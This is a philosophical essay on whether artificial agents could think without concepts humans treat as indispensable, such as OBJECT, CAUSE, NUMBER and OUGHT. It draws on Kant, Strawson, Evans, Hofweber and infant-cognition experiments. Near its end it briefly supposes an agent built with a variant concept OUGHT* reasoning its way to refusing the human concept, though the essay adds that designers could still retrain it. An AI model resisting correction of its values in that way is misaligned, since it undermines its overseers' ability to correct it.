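# Could artificial agents think without the concepts humans find indispensable?

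## What it would mean to think without a core concept

A concept is a component of thought, such as DOG or CAUSE, that a thinker can combine with others to form many different thoughts. (Capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the thing.) A thinker's conceptual scheme is all the concepts it uses, together with the ways they combine. Schemes differ in their more specialized concepts; sailors, for example, have some that bakers lack. Other concepts seem much harder to do without. Immanuel Kant held in the eighteenth century that there could be no experience without concepts such as CAUSE, and in the twentieth P. F. Strawson gave the concept of a material body a similar status. A core concept is one that someone has claimed is indispensable in this way. The claim may be that no human could think without the concept, or that no thinker of any kind could. An argument that humans need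 a concept doesn't by itself show that every thinker does.

An artificial agent is a built system that selects actions or outputs in pursuit of goals, whether or not it uses language. Such agents bear on the wider claim because their builders need not model them on human minds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to combine superhuman skill with errors that few humans would make. But a system with this mix of abilities could still have an ordinary set of concepts, so the case for missing concepts needs a separate example.

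### A room without things

Suppose a robot is in a room with some rolling balls, a cat and a swinging door. Its designers have divided the floor into ten thousand small squares. At any moment, the robot represents the room only as a list of numbers that record how red, warm and solid each square is, and in which direction each of these features is shifting. It uses a learned rule to predict the next moment's list from the current one. When a red ball rolls east, redness and solidity are high in one patch of squares, and the rule predicts high values a little further east. If the rule predicts high solidity where the robot stands, the robot moves to a square where the prediction is low. It dodges the balls, stays near the cat for warmth and gets through the door at the right moment.

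Nothing in the list stands for a ball. We can call this agent the feature-mapper. Many weather models similarly store pressure, temperature and wind at points on a grid, with no separate entry for the storm that a forecaster follows across the map.

Suppose two identical red balls roll towards each other, meet and roll apart. They may have bounced, or each may have slipped past the other. A person who blinked as they met would not know which ball was which, but would know that there was something to find out. For the feature-mapper, that question would not arise if both possibilities produced the same numbers, because it would have no way to represent them as different.

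OBJECT, in the sense at issue, is the concept of something that can move and change colour while remaining the same thing, as a ball can. A sceptic will say that the squares are themselves things, and that the feature-mapper keeps track of square 412 from one moment to the next much as people keep track of a ball. The comparison is partly right, but a square never moves, so it is not an object in this sense. Whether a thinker could keep track of places without any understanding of bodies is a separate question, and Strawson thought it could not.

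In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe a more alien agent, an AI map-maker that is free to redesign its own methods. Its maps need not use reference (picking out a thing) or predication (ascribing something to it). Cappelen and Dever suppose that it might go on to merge spatial, temporal and political relations until people could no longer recognise the results as maps. The feature-mapper is much less alien, because people have the concepts REDNESS and PLACE and could, with patience, read its list.

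### Does the feature-mapper have concepts at all?

What it would mean to think without a core concept depends partly on what concepts are, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, symbols inside the thinker. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, those beliefs can cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this account, they can do so because they are made of parts, such as DAVE and TALLER, in a definite arrangement. Whether an agent has the concept OBJECT then depends on whether it has an internal symbol for objects, and the feature-mapper has none.

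Daniel Dennett gave a well-known reason to doubt that a system's internal workings determine which concepts it has. It may make good sense to describe a chess computer as thinking that it should get its queen out early, even though no representation in its program has that content. An observer in the room would likewise describe the feature-mapper as thinking that the ball is coming. If a useful description were enough for having a thought, the feature-mapper would have the concept BALL, and cases of missing concepts would be very rare.

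A rival account treats concepts as abilities. To have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett favoured this view because he thought inner symbols explain nothing, since a symbol in the head needs a meaning just as much as a word does. His critics reply that it is unclear how abilities alone would let people think an unlimited number of new thoughts. On the ability account, the feature-mapper has part of the concept BALL. It responds differently where there are balls and where there aren't, but it can never infer that a ball that has come back is the same one that left.

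Others identify concepts with abstract objects, in particular with what Gottlob Frege called senses, the ways in which a thinker can have something in mind. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two senses, which is why it can be news that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke, who holds such a view, individuates each concept by the condition a thinker must meet to possess it. He thinks there may be concepts that humans will never acquire, because of their intellectual limits or because the sun will expand and end human life first. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence answer that those who take concepts to be mental representations can allow for these too, as types of representation that do not yet occur in any mind. Critics have long objected that nobody has explained, except by metaphor, what it is to "grasp" a sense.

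The accounts mostly agree that the feature-mapper lacks OBJECT, but they disagree about what would show this, for example inspecting its mechanism or running a long enough trial of what it can do.

### Evans's generality constraint

An agent that lacks the concept OBJECT may have other concepts or none at all. A thermostat responds to cold, but few people would credit it with the concept COLD. Many philosophers distinguish having concepts from merely responding to things by using the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. It holds that if a subject can think that *a* is *F*, it must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which it has a conception, and that *b* is *F*, for every object *b* of which it has a conception. Someone who can think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry can therefore think that the cat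 is hungry. Evans meant the constraint as a condition on theories of human thought, but Elisabeth Camp and Peter Carruthers later turned it into a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all.

The feature-mapper seems to pass the generality constraint. It can represent every pairing of feature and square, such as redness at square 9, warmth at square 9 and redness at square 10. But the constraint is rather easy to pass on this reading, since a blank table with enough rows and columns would allow the same pairings. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, explain why this is a worry. Anyone who applies the constraint has to settle what sort of ability is in question, what it takes to entertain a thought (must the thinker grasp what would make it true?), and how many of the possible recombinations the thinker must manage. Undemanding answers to all three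 questions make the constraint trivial, while demanding answers to all three make it implausible even for people. Evans himself exempted combinations that mix categories, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number, and he conceded that human thought may only approximate to the ideal. *The generality of particular thought* defends a weaker version of the constraint against his strong one.

Evans's wording is also biased, because it presupposes that thoughts divide into a subject and something ascribed to it. A mind that structured its thoughts differently would fail the test as he states it, or the test would not apply to it. Clapp and Duhau's reformulation is better because it requires only that a thinker who can entertain one complex representation can also entertain others formed by swapping its parts, within whatever grammar the system has. We can use this version of the constraint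 to show that an agent has concepts without assuming that OBJECT and PROPERTY are among them.

What counts as passing remains an open question. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the neural networks of the time were poor models of the mind, because nothing in their design guaranteed that a network able to represent John loving Mary could also represent Mary loving John. Today's networks recombine parts far better. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that the gap between their behaviour and people's is smaller than ever, and that people also recombine parts imperfectly. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) replies, in effect, that the dispute was about why minds of a given kind always behave systematically, not whether a network could. Good performance on recombination tasks is therefore some evidence of concepts,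 but it does not settle how the system is organised internally.

Nicholas Shea, answering critics in a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several legitimate definitions, so what counts as having a concept is partly a matter of choice. A narrow definition requires only general-purpose combination, and some computational systems and perhaps some animals meet it. A richer one also requires working memory, directed attention and the monitoring of one's own thinking. The narrow definition suits the present subject better, because the richer one includes so much human psychology that an unfamiliar thinker might fail to qualify before anyone had looked at what it could think.

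### Differences that are easy to confuse

Talk of "different concepts" covers a lot of ground, and most of it has nothing to do with missing core concepts.

In the mildest case, a thinker lacks only the word for a concept. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allows that people can have concepts for which their language has no word, and people often recognize a smell they struggle to name. A thinker may also have a concept that others lack, and Cappelen and Dever imagine a case where the others are people. A data-mining system is set to find out why lifespans in a town are falling. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, which all share a single factor that fits no human category.

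In other cases, two thinkers have concepts for the same things but divide them differently. The distinction between cutting and breaking seems obvious to English speakers, but not all cultures make it. An extreme example is Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to anything that is either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. A creature with a simple word for grue would be hard to learn from. But as Eklund points out in *AI and Alien Languages*, "grue" is just a predicate, with the same sort of function as "green".

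Lacking a concept outright is different, and it also happens in humans. Children seem not to have an explicit concept of belief, one they can put into words, until they are between three and four. Before then they think about many things, but not about beliefs as such. Most of the rest of their conceptual scheme is in place, so nobody infers that two-year-olds think in a completely different one.

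The feature-mapper lacks the whole category to which BALL and CAT belong, and so cannot have any thought that ascribes something to a persisting thing. Philosophers who discuss whether AI might think in truly foreign ways usually have differences on this scale in mind. However, Eklund notes that a creature might use unfamiliar categories *in addition to* the familiar ones. Such a creature would think strangely, but it would not be thinking without a core concept.

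### Having a concept and not using it

A thinker can have a concept without using it. A driver on an empty road may go for miles without thinking about herself and still have the concept SELF. Successful sorting, in turn, doesn't show that a thinker has a concept. English speakers clearly hear the difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, yet, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, they need not have any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

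A natural way to check whether an artificial agent lacks a concept or just has no use for it is to change the task so that the concept becomes useful. Suppose the designers now reward the robot for going back to whichever ball it touched first, when all the balls look alike. An agent that already had OBJECT but hadn't needed it should learn to do this quickly. The feature-mapper would have to learn something new. It might begin to track a further feature, having-been-touched-first, which moves across the squares along with one patch of redness. If it learned to do this for any patch as needed, it would have a way of marking individuals, and it would be hard to say what part of OBJECT it still lacked. A single failure would be weak evidence that the agent lacked the concept, since it could have many other causes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that even very capable AI systems may fail at seemingly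 obvious tasks.

### The usual candidates

The core concepts philosophers most often propose are object, identity, number, space, time, cause, self, mind, truth, negation and ought. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, Colin McGinn mentions a tradition with an overlapping list that includes universal logic, subject-predicate form, space and time, material particulars and devices such as "I" and "here".

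The feature-mapper shows that some of the concepts on the list depend on others. Without OBJECT, the only identity over time it can use is that of a square with itself. It has amounts but cannot count the balls, because that requires deciding what makes up one ball. It has SPACE in some form, and perhaps TIME in the thin sense that its rule runs from one moment to the next. A redness of zero can partly stand in for "not red here", but its list of features cannot represent that a square is *either* not red *or* not warm while leaving open which. That list also contains nothing about its own accuracy, which is where a use for TRUTH would begin. The feature-mapper represents the cat as a patch of moving warmth, with no wants or beliefs. The robot avoids solid squares without representing that it ought to. The description so far doesn't settle whether the feature-mapper has CAUSE or SELF, because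 it leaves out whether the rule can forecast the effects of the robot's own movements and how the robot's own square is marked.

### Possible, intelligible, actual

Whether an agent could think without one or more of these concepts involves three questions: whether such thought is possible, whether people could understand an agent that thought this way, and whether any existing system does. Such thought might be possible but never intelligible to people, or it might be possible and intelligible but not found in any existing system. Cappelen and Dever, who call their work exploratory, conclude that AIs could have contents no human shares and that people could still find ways to communicate with them. Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes sense.

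McGinn makes a similar sceptical argument. To think about someone's concept of red, a person must have the concept RED. So either people can conceive of the alien's concepts, in which case they share them and the scheme isn't alien, or they can only point at the alien and say "that scheme", with no idea what they are talking about. The argument looks weaker when the alien has fewer concepts than people do, rather than extra ones. People can describe the feature-mapper using only FEATURE, PLACE and AMOUNT, which they already have. McGinn could answer that redness-at-a-square is not quite the human RED, which applies primarily to things. The description above would then be only an approximation, but it was still good enough to predict what the robot would do.

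How an existing system acquired its abilities matters a great deal. One trained on human text learns from billions of sentences about things, causes and people, and it would be surprising if it learned none of that structure. Some philosophers doubt that it acquires the concepts themselves. *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) argues that language models such as GPT-3, a text-only system of the time, could not understand human languages because they performed only linguistic tasks. Cappelen and Dever add that English words in a system's output need not mean what they mean to people. Eklund takes that possibility seriously but sees no reason why a general-purpose learner couldn't acquire human sentences with exactly their structure.

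An agent trained only by acting, with rewards for success and no human text, does not inherit human concepts from language. Its concepts, if it has any, come from its surroundings, its goals and whatever its designers built in. If a list of features is enough to earn the reward, its training gives it no need to develop OBJECT. Many current systems are trained on text first and then rewarded for completing tasks. If one of them has OBJECT, it may have learned the concept from people, so this is weak evidence that every thinker must have it. Finding OBJECT in an agent trained without human text would be much better evidence that the world, or acting in it, requires the concept.

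## Arguments that every thinker needs certain concepts

Kant and Strawson argued that every possible thinker must have certain concepts. Each started from something he took thinkers to do, such as telling which of two events came first, and argued that they couldn't do it without those concepts. An argument that something must hold because thought or experience would be impossible without it is called a transcendental argument. Kant and Strawson didn't rely on experiments, which could never show that every possible thinker has the concept OBJECT, because the next agent tested might lack it.

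### Kant on substance and cause

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant listed twelve concepts that he thought all experience requires. He called them categories, and they include CAUSE and SUBSTANCE, the concept of something that lasts while its states change.

Kant argued for CAUSE by comparing two cases of seeing one thing after another. Someone looking over a house sees the roof and then the door. Someone watching a boat drift downstream sees it at the bridge and then at the mill. The roof and the door exist at the same time, while the boat reaches the mill only after it has passed the bridge, but the perceptions alone don't reveal this difference. Kant explained that the first person could have looked at the door before the roof, but the second could not have seen the boat at the mill before seeing it at the bridge. To think of the order as fixed, he argued, is to think that the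 later state follows the earlier one according to a rule, and that means applying the concept CAUSE. A creature without the concept could not tell a change in the world from a shift in its own attention. He argued similarly for SUBSTANCE that, because nobody perceives time itself, a thinker can notice a change only against something that lasts through it.

Kant's claim was about more than how human minds happen to work. As Conant recounts in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991), Kant rejected the suggestion that the Creator had implanted the categories in people as dispositions, because people could then say only that they were unable to think otherwise, which is "what the skeptic most desires". Kant exempted a mind that supplies its own objects by thinking of them, as God's might. An artificial agent gets its information from sensors or text, so the argument should cover it if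 it has experience in Kant's sense, meaning knowledge of objects gained through the senses. Someone could accept the argument and deny that the feature-mapper has or needs such experience.

Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), thought Kant had confused two kinds of necessity. If the boat went from the bridge to the mill, a person watching must see it in those places in that order. It doesn't follow that the boat had to go that way, since it might have drifted there by pure chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he still believed that somewhat weaker conclusions were defensible. One is that a self-conscious creature, which can think of its experiences as experiences, needs some concept of an object. Such a creature must be able to contrast experiences with things that are not experiences, and it can do this only if what it perceives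 gives it grounds for believing in independent things. The argument does not apply to an agent that never thinks about its own experiences, such as the feature-mapper.

### Strawson's argument for bodies

Strawson had already given a different argument in *Individuals* (1959), which starts from what it takes to pick out one particular thing. A woman can pick out a cup by looking at it. If the cup is out of sight, she needs a description, such as "the blue cup with the chipped handle". However detailed her description is, another cup somewhere, on a shelf exactly like hers, might fit it equally well. Strawson held that her thought is about this cup because she can relate it to something she perceives now, for example by thinking of it as the cup in the cupboard behind her.

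Relations of space and time make this possible. Every particular thing is some distance from here and some time from now, so a single framework of places and times, centred on the thinker's present surroundings, can include them all.

But the thinker also moves about, sleeps and looks away. If she could never judge that the cupboard she sees this morning is the one she saw last night, she would start a new framework each time she opened her eyes, with no way to connect it to the old one. To keep one framework, she must re-identify things and places, which means recognising them as the same after a gap in observation. Strawson argued from this that sceptics cannot coherently doubt all such judgements while still thinking in terms of the framework that depends on them.

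Strawson concluded that the basic things she re-identifies are material bodies, in a broad sense that includes cupboards and hills, because people pick out other particulars through bodies and need not pick out bodies through anything else. Places are not enough by themselves, since she recognises a place by what is in it or near it. She picks out a pain by whose pain it is, and scientists pick out unobservable particles through things they can observe. Events usually depend on things too (the fire is the fire in that house), and they don't form a lasting structure that could hold the framework together.

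A thinker that needs the concept OBJECT may also need CAUSE. Strawson placed causation among the concepts people use to explain facts, but Nachigami argues in a thesis on Strawson's work that identifying particulars depends on it. This has some plausibility, because part of what makes a cupboard the same one that was there last night is that its being there then explains its being there now.

Strawson described his subject as "a massive central core of human thinking which has no history". Whether infants and people of all cultures share such a core is partly an empirical matter, and McGinn complains in *Types of Metaphysics* that a description of how people think is really psychology or anthropology under a misleading name. If Strawson had only described human thinking, his work would tell us little about artificial agents. But he also gave an argument, and its steps include nothing peculiar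 to humans. They apply to any thinker that picks out particular things and loses sight of some of them, so the argument could apply more widely than his description of his subject suggests.

### A world of sounds

Strawson then asked whether a thinker could have the idea of things that exist independently of it without thinking of bodies. He imagined a creature whose only sense is hearing, and assumed that hearing alone gives no idea of space. The creature hears tunes start and stop. For it to think that a tune kept playing unheard, there has to be something like a place where the tune was.

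Strawson supplied a rough equivalent of space for a creature that experiences only sounds. He added a master sound, which the creature hears all the time and which slides up and down in pitch. The pitch determines which other sounds the creature can hear, much as the position of a radio's dial determines which station it picks up. When the master sound is low, the creature hears a slow tune. As the pitch rises, the tune fades and another replaces it. When the pitch falls again, the slow tune returns at a later point in the melody. The creature could then suppose that the slow tune had continued unheard at its own position in the range of pitches.

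According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson seems to have thought that this might work. If it does, thought about independent things doesn't have to be about bodies in space, though it does require something that plays the part of space. The tunes in the story also don't have to move from one pitch to another. The creature needs the idea of the same tune coming back, but it might not need the idea of a thing that can move, and so might not need OBJECT.

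In an influential 1980 commentary, Gareth Evans doubted that sounds alone could give the creature the idea of a tune playing unheard. People can think of a bell as able to sound when nobody is near because they think of it as having other properties, such as shape and weight, that explain how it would sound to someone nearby. The creature has only sounds to draw on. If Evans was right, something much more like a body may be needed after all.

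### An agent that sees everything

Strawson's listener loses things and finds them again, as people do, but some artificial agents never lose anything. A chess program receives the whole position at every move and can usually choose its move without any record of earlier moves. If the two white knights swapped squares, the position would be the same, so a program that didn't track which was which would play just as well.

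Chess programs can handle castling without following a rook around the board, even though the rule depends on the history of one particular rook. A king may not castle with a rook that has moved, even if the rook has since come back. Programs commonly store an extra mark that records whether castling on that side is still allowed. They can cancel it as soon as the king moves or any move starts or ends on the rook's corner square.

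Strawson's argument therefore gives no reason to think that the program needs OBJECT. Kant's argument for CAUSE doesn't apply to the program either. Kant describes a viewer who sees a house one part at a time and has to work out whether the scene has changed or she has only shifted her gaze. The program doesn't face this problem, because any difference between one chess position and the next is a change on the board.

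A follower of Strawson could answer that the chess program isn't thinking about an independent world. It doesn't need the idea that the board exists unobserved, because it always observes the board. This is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it must accept that an agent can play superb chess without the sort of thought the argument is about.

The argument has more force for agents that act in the physical world, because they rarely see everything. Suppose the feature-mapper's room goes dark and the robot has only a narrow lamp. It now has to keep estimates for the squares it can't see and keep track of which squares it is lighting. It can find its position by matching what the lamp shows against its stored numbers for the edges of the room. Many real robots do something similar with grid maps that record only which cells are occupied. Strawson himself recognised sentences such as "It is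 raining", which report a feature without ascribing it to any object, and the robot's map is a little like a collection of such sentences.

He could insist that a row of squares that stays solid is just a wall under another name. The robot does rely on something in the room staying put, but it may do so without representing the wall as one thing. So it takes a further argument to show that a thinker who needs a stable framework also needs the concept BODY.

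### Körner's and Stroud's objections

Stephan Körner attacked this style of argument in *The Impossibility of Transcendental Deductions* (1967). He pointed out that a set of concepts can be sufficient for experience without being the only set that is. He considered three ways to prove that a set is the only one, and rejected them all. A philosopher could compare the concepts with experience to which no concepts have been applied, but nobody has access to such experience. She could compare them with all their rivals, but she could not know that she had thought of every rival, and if she admitted a genuine one, she would have to give up her claim. Or she could examine how the concepts work for those who use them, but this would not show whether other thinkers could use different ones.

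Strawson's own work gives Körner some support. He concluded that bodies are basic by eliminating other candidates, such as events and experiences, which doesn't rule out candidates he didn't consider. When he imagined one alternative in detail, the world of sounds, he thought it might work.

A defender can reply that there is no need to examine the rivals one by one. If every thinker must do a certain thing, and doing it requires a certain concept, then every conceptual scheme contains that concept, including schemes that nobody has imagined. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the claim that every thinker must do that thing, and the chess program doesn't keep track of particular things across gaps in observation. So for re-identification, the argument can establish at most the conditional conclusion that any thinker that keeps track of things in this way needs a concept of things that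 last. Some recent theorems about capable agents are also conditional.

In *Transcendental Arguments* (1968), Barry Stroud objected to the use of these arguments against scepticism. Strawson had hoped to show that a sceptic could not coherently doubt that bodies go on existing when nobody perceives them. Stroud replied that people's way of thinking might require only that they *believe* this, or that the world look that way to them, and not that it be true. To get from the belief to the fact, Strawson would need a further principle, for example that a claim has meaning only if there is some way to find out whether it is true. Anyone who could establish that principle could use it directly against the sceptic, without the transcendental argument. Strawson later adopted a different response to scepticism.

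Stroud's weaker conclusion will disappoint anyone who wants to refute the sceptic, but it may be enough to settle which concepts a thinker needs. A thinker that must believe in lasting bodies must have the concept of a lasting body, whether or not there are any. Suppose the robot's room is a simulation and there are no balls. If the robot could not think without believing in balls, it would still have the concept BALL.

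However, a critic can extend Stroud's objection to the belief itself. If the defender claims that a thinker must believe in lasting things, the critic can reply that it need only work *as if* it believed in them. The robot in the dark room seems to do that. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what concepts are. On the ability account, a robot that does enough of what the concept BODY is used for has that concept, but on the inner-symbol account, it can do those things without the concept.

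### Thinkers with a different logic

Logical concepts such as NOT and IF seem even harder to give up than OBJECT, because any argument for giving them up would have to use some of them. In 1893 Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted the ones people accept. He said that a logician who treats logic as a branch of psychology could only report that one set of laws holds for people and another for these beings, whereas Frege himself would call the beings' way of thinking a new kind of madness.

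It is unclear whether the mad beings, who reject the laws of logic, are thinking, and Conant finds support in Frege for both answers. Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think "if one is to think at all", which suggests that beings who rejected them would not be thinking. But he also regarded logic as a science of the most general truths, and someone can be wrong about a truth while still thinking about it.

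Descartes had taken a more permissive view. He held that God could have made contradictions true, although no human could comprehend how. People can know this without grasping it, he thought, just as they can touch a mountain but can't put their arms around it. In the terms used earlier, he thought reality might have been logically alien, but never in a way intelligible to people. Conant traces an opposing tradition from Kant through Frege to Wittgenstein, in which there is no such possibility to know about. Someone who asks whether logically alien thought is possible must first grasp what it would be, and on this view she only seems to grasp it. She therefore hasn't asked a real question, and answering "no" would be as confused as answering "yes".

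Nicola Spinelli, reviewing *The Logical Alien*, a 2020 volume of essays on Conant's paper, traces this result to the assumption that to grasp a thought one must grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. Edmund Husserl rejected that assumption. People understand "round square" well enough to judge that there are none, even though they can't picture one. Proofs by contradiction seem to support Husserl, since mathematicians suppose something impossible whenever they write one. If he was right, people can sensibly ask whether logically alien thought is possible, and may still conclude that it isn't.

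Much milder differences in logic already exist. In classical logic, the standard kind, a statement follows from the denial of its denial. Intuitionists, who use a more cautious logic, reject this rule, and nobody concludes that they aren't thinking. Any logical core that all thinkers share must therefore be smaller than classical logic. Hilary Putnam once proposed a very small one, the principle that not every statement is both true and false. Even a system that tolerates contradictions can satisfy this principle. For example, a company's database may record both that a customer has moved and that she hasn't, and the company can still send bills as long as the system doesn't infer from the contradiction that every other record is false too.

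None of this shows that every thinker must have the concept NOT. Frege's beings need that concept, or something close to it, to reject a law about negation. But the feature-mapper has no way to deny anything, so it can neither accept nor reject the law of non-contradiction. Frege would have said that the robot has no thoughts, even though it can dodge the balls, because on his account anyone who grasps a thought faces the question of whether to affirm or deny it. By that standard every thinker does need something like NOT, but largely because of what Frege counted as thought.

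### Concepts a thinker could not rationally replace

Philosophers who want to improve human concepts have a practical reason to ask whether some cannot be improved. Eklund (2023), in *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, asks whether people could in principle revise or replace any concept they start with, or whether some are immune. Hofweber (2022), in *Inescapable concepts*, distinguishes three ways a concept might be immune. A *hardwired* concept is one that a particular mind cannot lose by any method. An *inevitable* concept is one that every thinker must have in order to think at all, and Hofweber suggests that Kant's categories were meant to be of this kind. An *inescapable* concept is one that its owner could perhaps lose through drugs or brain manipulation, but could never replace rationally, by her own standards, for the purpose of inquiry.

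His example of OUGHT shows how a concept could be inescapable. Suppose someone offers Ann a substitute, OUGHT*, that differs from OUGHT about what to do in a few cases. Ann considers whether she ought to switch. By the standard she now uses, switching would sometimes lead her to do what she ought not to do, because she would do what she ought* to do instead. The same reasoning applies to any other substitute that differs from OUGHT about what to do.

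Hofweber sketches a similar argument for NUMBER. Asking whether there is a better concept than the one Ann has amounts to asking whether the number of better concepts is greater than zero. If she gave up NUMBER and the concepts tied to it, she could no longer ask whether any of her concepts needed improving, and it seems irrational to give up that ability deliberately. He offers these arguments as outlines, and adds AGENCY, FACT and the logical concepts as further candidates.

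Strictly, Hofweber says, a concept is inescapable only *for* a particular thinker, so an inescapable concept need not be one that all thinkers have. Someone who reasons classically can use classical logic to show that her concept of negation is sound, so by her standards she would lose a valid form of reasoning if she adopted the intuitionist's concept. By his standards, the intuitionist has no better reason to adopt hers. If Hofweber is right about logic, each has an inescapable concept that the other can think without.

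Hofweber allows that other creatures might have started with FACT* and TRUTH* and be just as unable to give them up rationally. This raises the worry that thinkers could be stuck with a concept even if it describes the world badly. He answers that people are entitled to start from the concepts they have unless they find a reason to think them inferior, and that the existence of alternatives is not by itself such a reason. When people ask which concepts are better for finding out what is true, the answer is FACT, because FACT* serves a different activity with a different aim. This may justify people in keeping FACT, but it gives the other creatures no reason to adopt it.

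An artificial agent built with OUGHT* could reason as Ann did and refuse to adopt OUGHT. Its designers could still retrain it, because Hofweber's arguments concern only what a thinker could rationally choose for itself. His argument also gives no reason to expect an agent that never had OUGHT, or anything like it, to acquire the concept, since Ann has to use OUGHT to conclude that she should keep it.

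## Which concepts all humans share

Strawson thought that people everywhere share a core of concepts. Psychologists and linguists can test this by studying infants, who have had little time to learn concepts from adults, and adults in remote communities, who have had little of the schooling that might spread a concept around the world.

### What infants seem to start with

In *Core systems in human cognition*, the psychologists Kinzler and Spelke (2007) argue that humans begin life with four separate systems, which Spelke calls core knowledge, for representing objects, agents, number and places. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) counts six, adding one for shapes and one for social beings.

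The object system follows a few principles: an object moves as one connected whole, travels along an unbroken path, and affects another object's motion only by touching it. Infants use these principles to work out where a partly hidden thing ends and where a moving thing will stop. They can keep track of only about three objects at once, and the system doesn't work for piles of sand. Adults who follow moving objects by eye have nearly the same limit, three or four. So do the Pirahã, an isolated people of the Amazon, who also distinguish objects from other stuff. Kinzler and Spelke take the recurring limit as a sign that all these people use the same system.

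Infants don't expect agents to obey the rules for objects. They expect an agent to pursue a goal efficiently, but they don't interpret the movements of inanimate things this way. The number system is approximate, and how easily it distinguishes two quantities depends on their ratio, so 8 dots and 16 dots are easier to tell apart than 16 and 24. The system for places represents the layout of surfaces. Young children who lose their bearings in a room use its shape to regain them, and in some experiments they ignore an obvious clue such as a coloured wall.

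It is less clear whether these systems supply concepts. Spelke describes them as automatic and unconscious, falling between perception and explicit concepts. An infant who tracks a ball behind a sofa already does something the feature-mapper can't. But under Evans's generality constraint, she has a concept of that ball only if she can combine the idea of it with the other things she can think about, and tracking the ball doesn't show whether she can.

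### One doll and another

Karen Wynn published the best-known infant experiment on number in 1992. She explained to Education Week (1992) that infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so an infant who can add should look longer at a wrong answer. Wynn showed five-month-olds a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and the infants saw a second doll go behind the screen. When the screen dropped, there were either two dolls or only one. Other infants saw two dolls at the start and watched a hand take one away. Both groups looked longer at the wrong number. In a further experiment with 16 infants, Wynn added one doll to another and then revealed either two or three. The infants looked at three dolls for 11.9 seconds on average and at two for 10.0. Wynn concluded that humans have an innate ability to do arithmetic.

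Many laboratories have since tried to repeat the result. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) pooled 26 samples with a total of 550 infants. Infants looked longer at the wrong number in 22 of the samples, and the average difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. Journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so the true effect may be smaller. Four of five checks for this bias suggested that it was minor or moderate, but the fifth reduced the effect almost to zero. The effect was reliable with puppet stages but not with computer screens, possibly because the person moving the puppets knows which outcome is coming and might influence the infant.

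A replication that the pooled analysis did not include was very clear. Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, repeated the procedure with 34 infants aged four or five months. The infants looked at impossible outcomes for 17.8 seconds on average and at possible ones for 10.4, and 31 of the 34 looked longer at the impossible ones. (The researchers had to discard data from another 28 infants, mostly because they moved too much.)

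Bremner and his colleagues also recorded where on the stage the infants looked, and the results count against Wynn's explanation. In one condition, a hand took away one of two toys, but both were there when the screen dropped. An infant who had worked out that there should be *one* toy would have reason to look longer at both, because together they make the wrong number. An infant who was following each toy separately would look longer at the one that should have gone. Of the 17 infants in this condition, 15 looked longer at that toy. When two toys were the correct result, only 10 of 17 looked longer at the toy in that position. Bremner and his colleagues conclude that infants track objects, which may be where an understanding of number starts. Infants who do this represent each toy separately and need no symbol for TWO.

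If that is right, Wynn's experiment is better evidence for OBJECT than for NUMBER. But the infants' grasp of objects is rather limited. In *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, Simon, Hespos and Rochat sometimes swapped one doll for a different character behind the screen. The infants reacted to a wrong number of dolls whether or not a doll had been swapped.

The doll experiments have held up better than some other famous claims about infants. In 2007 a team reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it back. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a 2025 study, retested the claim and found evidence against it. The 567 babies, tested in 37 laboratories, showed no preference for the helper, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* The babies may still have understood what the puppets were trying to do, so the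 result doesn't refute the idea of a core system for agents. But it is a reason to be cautious about findings from a few small samples, which much of the work on infants relies on.

### Adults without exact numbers

The concept EXACT NUMBER lets a thinker treat seven things and eight things as different in number, however similar the two groups look. The approximate number system can't do this, and some adults may not do it either.

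The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have no counting routine and no words for exact numbers above three. Pierre Pica and colleagues tested them in 2004. As Kinzler and Spelke report, Mundurukú adults with no mathematical instruction could compare large collections and add and subtract them approximately. Their precision depended on the ratio between the collections' sizes, as it does for infants. These results support a universal sense of *approximate* number. They don't show that the Mundurukú lack EXACT NUMBER, because people can have a concept without a word for it.

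The Pirahã provide a stronger case. Researchers disagree about whether their language has words for "one", "two" and "many" or no number words at all. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, a review, reports that they did very poorly when Peter Gordon asked them in 2004 to match quantities of objects. It also repeats the linguist Daniel Everett's claim that they seem unable to add one and one. That claim is less odd if five-month-olds who appear to do the same sum are only keeping track of dolls.

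Michael Frank and colleagues tested the Pirahã again in 2008 and argued that number words are a tool for remembering and comparing quantities. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* interprets the Pirahã experiments similarly. The participants succeeded at several tasks that required exact number, but had trouble with larger collections and with collections they had to remember. On this interpretation, they have the concept of exact number and lack only a memory aid, much as someone without pencil and paper might understand long division and still get it wrong.

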